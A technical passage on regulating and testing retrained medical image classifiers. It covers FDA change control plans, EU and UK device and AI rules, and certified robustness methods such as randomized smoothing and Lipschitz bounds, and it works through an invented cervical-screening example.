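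If a retrained model misses a criterion in the FDA-authorised plan and the manufacturer releases it anyway, the FDA considers this a deviation from the plan. A deviation generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that a company may not sell, and the FDA can seize them or go to court. The manufacturer can instead keep the old version or submit the new one for ordinary review.

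A plan should also guard against bio-creep, for example by comparing each candidate with the version the FDA originally reviewed. Similarly, if a new device uses the updated one as its predicate, Section 515C requires a comparison with the predicate as it was before any changes under its plan. However, a modified version can itself become a predicate after the FDA clears it in a later 510(k).

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users about the plan, warn them that updates may alter the device's performance, and describe each implemented change and the device's current performance.

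### Which FDA documents are final

The FDA finalized its guidance on change control plans in December 2024 and issued the current edition in August 2025. Manufacturers must follow section 515C and the regulations, but they may choose a different approach from the one in the guidance if it satisfies the law. The word "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation.

On 6 January 2025, the FDA published a 67-page draft guidance that covers AI devices more broadly, including risks, data and user interfaces over a product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It also covers what a marketing submission should include (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

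The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version of this draft on its B-list, for documents the agency intends to publish "as resources permit". A separate guidance on change control plans for all medical devices was on the A-list of priorities. The fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, but the FDA had not committed to publishing B-list documents by then. A manufacturer should treat the January 2025 text as a draft unless the FDA's guidance database shows a final version.

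### The precision study for IDx-DR

For some devices, the FDA requires evidence about repeat images. When it authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, it created a new class of retinal diagnostic software with binding conditions, in 21 CFR 886.1100. Clinical data must show how much the device's output varies with the user and the camera. The statistical analysis may not treat several samples from one patient as independent without good reason. The manufacturer also needs a protocol that defines which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This protocol helps identify changes that need a new submission, whereas a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to get them approved in advance.

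The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes a precision study of 24 people, half of whom had more than mild retinopathy. Each went through the full imaging procedure ten times, normally with at least 15 minutes between examinations. Three operators took the photographs with two cameras of the same model. The software rejected five of the 240 sets of images for poor quality. The summary reports 99.6% agreement, with 23 people getting the same result every time and one getting nine negative results and one positive.

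This percentage counts 234 of 235 results as consistent. The ten examinations of the person with the inconsistent result form 45 pairs, nine of which disagree. Averaged over all 24 people, the disagreement rate between two examinations is about 0.8%, far below the rates of more than 20% in the cervical studies. IDx-DR works with only one camera model, rejects poor images and bases each result on four photographs, which could help explain the difference.

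The study was too small to show that such changes are rare. One person in 24 is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1% to 21%. The summary does not give the distance between participants' scores and the threshold, and people with clearly healthy or diseased eyes would be unlikely to change class. One odd result is also too few to separate the effects of operator, camera and chance.

All five sets excluded for "insufficient quality" came from one person, who therefore can't have had ten identical diagnostic results, contrary to what the summary implies. If "insufficient quality" counts as a different result, 25 of that person's 45 pairs disagree, and the average disagreement rate rises from 0.8% to about 3%. This is still low, but a clinic would notice the difference because each rejected set requires more photographs or a referral.

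Other retinal programs have gone through similar tests. Innolitics lists a 62-person repeatability and reproducibility study for EyeArt, and the summary for Aeye Health's device reports a precision study across operators and devices. But 21 CFR 886.1100 applies only to retinal diagnostic software, so the maker of a cervical or skin classifier would have to check the conditions for its own type of device.

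### What IEC 62304 asks of regression testing

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. Manufacturers commonly use it to show regulators that their software process is sound, although it is not a law. It defines regression testing as checking that a change has not harmed functions, reliability or performance, or introduced new defects.

The standard sorts software into classes A, B and C by the harm a failure could cause. For classes B and C, the manufacturer must run suitable regression tests whenever it adds a new or changed component to software it has already integrated. If it changes the software during system testing, it must repeat or adapt the tests, check for unintended side effects and reassess the risks. The same process applies to updates after release. Records must identify the tested version well enough for someone to repeat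 the test.

IEC 62304 governs the process a developer follows, not the accuracy of a neural network. It does not specify how many images to test or how many negative flips to accept, so a developer could satisfy it with a weak set of test images. The suite of exact-score comparisons, flips, near-duplicate pairs and past failures would fit within this process, but the standard does not require those tests.

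Device manufacturers do have a common rule for choosing the size of a pass/fail test. Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025), in *Navigating the EU AI Act*, a paper about inspecting devices in factories, give the formula for a test that allows no failures, which is the earlier calculation for zero negative flips solved for n:

n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(reliability)

For 95% confidence and 99% reliability, n is 299. A team could use this rule to check that a new server reproduces the old scores. If 299 randomly chosen image files all pass, the team can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such files would. The rule is unsuitable for testing sensitivity, because a classifier that finds 90% of cancers would almost certainly miss some of 299 cancers.

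### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), software that informs diagnosis generally belongs to class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. The manufacturer must tell the notified body in advance about substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices the system covers. If the notified body has individually certified a device's technical file, it must also approve changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. For other devices, the manufacturer's contract with the notified body often lists the changes that the body wants to review.

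The MDR's rule on "significant changes" applies to older devices that Article 120 allows to stay on sale for a transitional period under certificates from the previous rules. They can stay on sale this way only if their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. Official EU guidance, MDCG 2020-3, counts changes to an algorithm as significant, while a simple bug fix or security update usually is not. Retraining an older classifier could therefore require its manufacturer to get a full MDR certificate first.

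The EU AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body. These are the main ones for a changed model, as the Act stood when the EU adopted it in 2024:

- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't demand identical scores.
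- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can trace how it behaved.
- Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and that formed part of the first assessment generally don't count as substantial.
- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on performance after release.

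*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law moved the start of these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products such as medical devices, 2 August 2028. The second date replaces the 2 August 2027 start that Zanon Diaz and colleagues gave for AI in regulated products. Manufacturers should work from the amended text rather than the 2024 version.

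Zanon Diaz and colleagues explain that systems already on the market come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. Retraining an old classifier could therefore make it subject to all of the Act's duties. In 2025, the technical standards for accuracy and robustness were still being developed, so manufacturers had no agreed European method for proving compliance.

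The AI Act's exception for planned changes resembles the American plan, but it does not replace the MDR's requirements. A retraining that needs no new assessment under the AI Act may still need a notified body's approval under the MDR.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover diagnostic software, and the EU AI Act does not apply as domestic law. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In 2023, the British regulator (the MHRA), the FDA and Health Canada jointly published five principles for predetermined change control plans. Under these principles, plans should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. The principles are guidance and do not give a British manufacturer the legal exemption that section 515C provides.

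### One retrained classifier under both systems

The cervical classifier in the invented release report shows how the two routes work. Version 4.2 combined new weights with a new image library. Suppose the team has corrected the library's colour fault, all pixel arrays now match those of version 4.1, and the classifier has an authorised American plan. The plan allows retraining on photographs from devices A, B and C but does not mention the library. It also requires sensitivity on each device to be non-inferior within 5 percentage points.

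The team first assesses the library change separately. Since the library no longer changes any pixels, the team can reasonably document it as a change that needs no submission. If the pixels still differed enough to alter results, the library change would probably need a new 510(k), even though the plan covers the new weights.

The team then follows the protocol for the weights. The corrected version still fails the 5-point criterion on device C, because the test set includes too few women photographed with that device. The team can keep version 4.1, collect more cases if the protocol allows it, or submit the new version for ordinary review. It can't drop the criterion for device C or release the new version only on devices A and B unless the plan allows it.

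In the EU, the American authorisation has no legal effect. The team updates its risk analysis and technical file and asks its notified body whether the retraining needs approval. The notified body may ask for more evidence from device C or accept limiting the classifier's use to the other two devices. Once the AI Act's duties apply, the team must also check whether its first conformity assessment covered this kind of retraining. If it didn't, and the change affects compliance with the Act, the classifier needs a new assessment.

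Much of the testing in this example goes beyond what the law spells out:

| Requirement or practice | Status |
|---|---|
| New FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Binding |
| Following an authorised change control plan when using it to release an update | Binding |
| Measuring variation between users and cameras | Binding for retinal diagnostic software in the US |
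| Telling the notified body about substantial changes | Binding in the EU |
| Automatic logs and monitoring under the AI Act | Binding once the postponed duties apply |
| Test images from sites that supplied no training data | FDA guidance |
| Regression testing under IEC 62304 | Voluntary standard, widely used |
| Counting negative flips, running in silent mode, keeping the old version ready | Common practice |

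A hospital can adopt the practices in the last row without waiting for a regulator. Kadoury and colleagues require every model shown to clinicians on their platform to have a versioned label that lists its intended use, known failures and last revalidation date. The platform also logs the inputs, outputs and model version for every result. Kadoury and colleagues link these labels, which include criteria for updates, to the FDA's guidance on change control plans. They warn that running open-source software on a hospital's own computers does not remove any regulatory obligations.

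## Which stability guarantees can be given

Regulators don't require a classifier to give stable scores, but a manufacturer can put a stability claim in its specification, and a hospital can ask for one. The strongest claim is that the same image file always gets the same score. A weaker claim allows the image to change by less than a stated distance. The weakest claim limits only how often, across a group of patients, repeat photographs of the same patient give different results, but it is the only one of the three that covers repeat photographs.

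### Identical scores for identical files

A manufacturer can promise exactly the same score for the same file if it fixes the weights, image decoder, libraries, settings, batch size and hardware. Reruns alone can't justify this promise, because even 299 matching files don't rule out rare exceptions. The manufacturer also needs to know that every operation in the program is deterministic.

A guarantee of identical scores no longer holds once a hospital installs a new graphics driver. At start-up, the software can compare its environment with the approved list and warn staff of any difference. On another type of GPU, the manufacturer can usually guarantee only that scores will stay within a small tolerance.

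### No class change within a stated pixel distance

If an alteration changes the pixel values by d₁, d₂ and so on, its length is

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

A certificate is a proof that no alteration shorter than a stated radius changes the predicted class of a particular image. Testing many altered copies can't prove this, because an untested alteration might still change the class. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an alteration of length 1 could change one value from black to white or 100 values by about 25 of 255 brightness levels each.

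Randomized smoothing produces such certificates for almost any network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a noise level σ and train the network on images with that much random noise, because a network trained only on clean images may misclassify noisy ones.
2. Make 100 copies of the new image, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and note the class that the network chooses most often.
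3. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many fall in that class. From this count, calculate p, a lower confidence limit for the true share.
4. If p is above 0.5, report the class and the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise, give no result.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 0.58. The formula works because a small alteration shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, an alteration of length D reduces the majority's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ). An alteration of length 0.3 could reduce it from 99% to 87%, and one of length 0.58 could reduce it to 50%, at which point the majority may change.

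The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so the manufacturer has to measure the vote's sensitivity and specificity. The share p is not a probability of disease. The certificate also doesn't show that the class is correct. If the vote classifies a precancer as normal, the certificate only proves that the vote would also classify slightly altered copies of the image as normal.

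Certifying a large radius requires many copies. Even if all 100,000 copies fall in the same class, p can't exceed 0.99993 at the 99.9% confidence level that Cohen and colleagues used, which limits R to 0.95 when σ is 0.25. With 1,000 copies, the limit is 0.62. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took them 110 seconds. Classifying it without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program gave no result for 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still used 10,000 copies per image to estimate the shares.

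An altered image inside the radius can also get no result, because the majority vote is too narrow to confirm. So the manufacturer can promise that the image won't get the opposite class, but not that it will get the same result. This promise has a small chance of being wrong because the noise is random. Saving one set of noise patterns for all images makes the vote deterministic, but an unlucky set could then affect many certificates at once.

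### Why a second photograph usually falls outside the radius

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Brightening all of them by 0.01 is a change of length 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9, almost seven times the certified radius of 0.58. Even brightening the whole image by one level out of 255 is a change of length 1.5, which the certificate doesn't cover.

A second photograph usually differs much more than that. If the 196,608 values of a cropped cervical photograph typically change by 0.05 between two exposures, the distance between the photographs is about 22, or 38 times the radius. Before attempting certification, a team can calculate this distance for its own repeat images and check whether any realistic radius would cover them.

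The certificate is more useful for small differences in image decoding. A radius of 0.58 covers any change of one brightness level in up to about 22,000 of the 150,528 values, or about one in seven. A new JPEG decoder that stays within this limit could not change a certified image's class. A resizing method that changes every value slightly could easily exceed that limit.

### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the network's output can change. For a classifier with one logit z, a bound of L means that for any two images A and B,

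|z(A) − z(B)| ≤ L × distance(A, B)

An alteration to the image cannot change the class if it is shorter than the radius |z − t| / L, where z is the image's logit, t is the logit at the decision threshold, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the logit. A score of 0.98 has a logit of 3.9, so with a threshold of 0.5 (t = 0) and L = 10, the radius is 0.39. Calculating the radius takes only one ordinary run of the software, with no random noise.

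A useful L is hard to find. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that multiplying the bounds of the individual layers gives a valid limit, but usually one that is far too high. If each of 20 layers could at most double a difference, the product would be about a million, and the radius in the example would shrink to 0.000004. Developers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a difference, so the whole network has L = 1. They typically do this with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths.

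Brau and colleagues compare the two kinds of network around one small photograph. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the leading class was 10.2 points ahead of the next, but this lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. The network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24. A high score from an ordinary network is therefore not evidence of a large radius.

The restriction makes it harder for the network to separate similar images, which lowers accuracy. It also rules out some designs. The attention layers in standard vision transformers have no finite Lipschitz bound, so developers have to replace them.

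Errors in the certification software can invalidate the proof. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one widely cited method that found exploitable flaws in its reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, but the testers found class-changing alterations within that distance for an even larger share of the set. One common algorithm estimates L from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Rounding can also break a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. The manufacturer therefore needs to check the code and number format as well as the formula.

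### How much accuracy certification costs

Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for this kind of distance, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). In the table, "certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and can certify at the stated distance. The smoothing results come from Cohen and colleagues, and the Lipschitz results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026). The last column is calculated from the distances and assumes that ImageNet photographs are 224 by 224 pixels. CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 by 32.

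| Method and images | Distance | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Largest uniform brightness change covered, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 |
| Smoothing, ImageNet | 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Lipschitz, ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 0.1 |
| Lipschitz, ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 0.7 |
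| Lipschitz, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 0.6 |
| Lipschitz, CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 1.9 |

An ordinary ResNet-50, the design that Cohen and colleagues smoothed, classifies about 76% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Smoothing at the lowest noise level in the table therefore lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points, even when no certificate was required. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a two-class medical model might lose less, but a developer would have to measure this. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, could hide the fine detail that some diagnoses depend on.

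The 2026 Lipschitz network improves on earlier ones, which certified 14.2% of ImageNet photographs at a distance of 1. It certified fewer than smoothing did in 2019, although the two tests were not matched and its certificates are not subject to random error. The ImageNet version has two billion weights. The CIFAR-10 version also needed artificially generated training images, and Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Few medical collections could be doubled repeatedly to achieve larger gains.

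Recent smoothing methods first clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 92.0% on handwritten digits at a distance of 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method. In a medical image, the cleaning step might remove a small lesion along with the noise. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher certified accuracy and almost tenfold faster certification when distance is instead measured as the sum of the absolute pixel changes. However, its method passes the noise through a linear approximation of the network, so a manufacturer relying on this method would have to show that the certificate allows for the approximation error.

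Certificates also don't carry over to a retrained model. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports large differences in certified robustness between models trained with different random seeds, so the manufacturer has to certify each set of weights separately.

### Certificates for brightness and rotation

A certificate limited to one kind of change can cover larger changes. For brightness, the software makes many copies of the image, adds a single random amount b to every pixel value in each copy instead of separate noise to each value, and takes the majority class. If b has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the majority's share is at least 0.99, the certified brightness change is 0.05 × 2.33, or about 0.12. This covers the change of 0.01 that the pixel certificate did not.

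The calculation assumes that brightness changes add up. In a real photograph they may not, because a pixel that is already white can't become brighter. The certificate also covers only brightness changes that are equal across the whole image. It doesn't cover a lamp that moves to the left, which brightens one side of the cervix and may create a new reflection.

Rotation is harder because the software must blend neighbouring pixels to fill the new grid. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 15, so a certificate must allow for that difference. *TSS* (2020) calculates a limit on the blending error and adds pixel noise to cover it. It can also handle rotation combined with changes in brightness. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certified rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction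 for half the images in a simplified version of ImageNet.

Other methods calculate limits on the network's output for every angle in a range, without random sampling. These calculations used to be too slow for training. Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, made them 60 to 42,600 times faster and trained networks to be certifiable this way. Without such training, very few images may be certified. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested an ordinary classifier that judges whether a runway is visible from an aircraft. It could certify 16% of images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of one degree. The remaining images may still keep their class, because a cautious method often fails to prove that a stable result is stable.

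*CC-Cert* (2021) gives a weaker guarantee that may be more practical. It bounds the probability that a random change from a stated range, such as a combined rotation and shift, alters the prediction. A team could set that range from its real repeat images. The guarantee would still cover only altered copies of one file, and real repeat radiographs produced much more variation than simulated shifts and rotations.

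### Certification of medical classifiers

Evidence from medical images is still limited. Brau and colleagues mention Lipschitz networks that outline structures in medical images, and *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about such images. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* describes MedRDF, which takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions for noisy copies of an image, without retraining the classifier. Its developers tested it on COVID-19 and skin images.

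Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, tried to certify calibration instead of the class. They grouped predictions on 11 medical image tasks by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. For alterations up to a length of 0.1, their upper limit on the gap is the sum of three terms:

observed gap + allowance for sampling error + L × 0.1

On the eight tasks where the test images resembled the earlier ones, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the groups. But it was typically 0.3 to 0.5 above the actual gap, so a group with an actual gap of 0.05 might have a limit of 0.45. On three tasks where the test images differed from the earlier ones, the limit held for only 23% to 57% of groups with a ResNet-18 classifier.

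These limits are also not strict guarantees. Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the slope at the original image, but the slope may be steeper nearby. Their allowance for sampling error covers chance differences between groups of patients, but not the loss of accuracy when an alteration changes the predicted class. The method is better suited to comparing models than to guaranteeing stability in a specification.

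Training a classifier against worst-case alterations may not help it handle ordinary ones. In *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, a classifier trained on adversarial examples did not perform well on images with common disturbances. A manufacturer that wants to claim stability across ordinary repeat images therefore has to test its classifier on such images.

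### A bound from repeat images

Suppose a team photographs 300 randomly chosen patients twice, and the classifier puts both photos of each patient in the same class. By the same calculation as for zero negative flips, the team can state with 95% confidence that the true disagreement rate is below about 1%. After n pairs without a disagreement, this upper limit is about 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 pairs.

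One disagreement among the 300 pairs raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. Planning for none is risky, because a classifier with a true disagreement rate of 0.5% would produce no disagreements in 300 pairs only 22% of the time. A larger study can allow for some disagreements. With ten among 2,000 pairs, the limit is only 0.85%.

The same calculation gives a higher but still usable limit for the cervical classifier in Zambia. Results for 23 of 920 women changed between normal and precancer, so the 95% upper limit for such changes is 3.5%. For any change of class, the 198 disagreements give an upper limit of about 24%.

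These limits hold only if the patients are a random sample of the population named in the claim. The earlier rules for repeat-image studies also apply, including using one image pair per patient and fixing the selection criteria before the team sees any scores.

### Where the bound stops applying

A bound on the disagreement rate estimated from one camera's images doesn't apply to another camera. *Strategies to Improve the Robustness and Generalizability of Deep Learning Segmentation*, a review of brain imaging, lists scanner type and imaging protocol among the sources of variation. A new device can change the images in ways that don't appear in any of the 300 pairs, and taking more pairs with the old device would not fix this.

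Small subgroups have a similar problem. If only 15 of the 300 patients belong to a subgroup and none of their pairs disagree, the upper limit on the subgroup's disagreement rate is 18%, compared with 1% for all 300 patients. The study gives no limit for a subgroup with no patients in it. Each additional subgroup claim also adds a chance of error. To support a 1% limit in each of ten subgroups, with 95% confidence that all ten claims hold, a team needs about 530 pairs per subgroup and no disagreements.

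The limit also gives little information about a particular patient, because it is an average. A disagreement rate of 1% could mean that every patient has a 1% chance of conflicting results, or that 98% of patients have no such risk while the other 2% have scores so close to the threshold that their two photographs disagree half the time. Even if ten more photographs of one woman were all put in the same class, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one differs would be 26%.

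Comparing a new version with the old one puts an upper bound on the loss of accuracy, but not on how often the new version gives different results for two photographs of the same case. Each new version therefore also needs its own repeat-image study.

### Wording a specification

The cervical classifier from the invented release report can serve as an example. Suppose its corrected version 4.2 has passed its release tests, and that 115 pairs disagreed in a study of 1,000 women photographed twice with device A. Its manufacturer could defend this sentence about identical files:

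"With the listed hardware, software and settings, version 4.2 gives exactly the same score each time it processes the same image file."

The evidence for a guarantee of identical scores would be a complete record of the environment, a review showing that every operation is deterministic, and identical results from reruns and restarts on each type of machine the guarantee covers.

For repeat photographs, the 95% upper limit is 13.3%, so the manufacturer could write:

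"When trained staff photograph a woman twice at one screening visit with device A, the two results fall in different classes for no more than 14% of women (95% confidence)."

This needs the study protocol, one pair per woman from the intended screening population, and the number of women without a usable pair. A clinic can use a figure of 14% to judge how often to expect a conflict, though the figure may put off buyers. A claim for device C would need a separate study.

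If the manufacturer also added randomized smoothing and validated the resulting classifier, it could write:

If a result is marked "certified", no change to the image file of length less than 0.5 would produce the opposite class. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The supporting file would need the confidence calculation, a check of the certification code, the share of images that receive a certificate, and the smoothed classifier's accuracy. The specification should also explain that brightening every pixel of a photograph by one level changes the image by more than this length.

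Two other sentences would not be defensible:

"The classifier always gives the same patient the same result."

No sample can prove this for every patient, and the 115 disagreements in the study directly contradict it.

"The classifier is certified robust, so changes in lighting, position or camera do not affect its results."

A pixel certificate covers only changes within its radius, and a brightness or rotation certificate covers only that kind of change to an existing image. Neither covers a new photograph taken with another camera.
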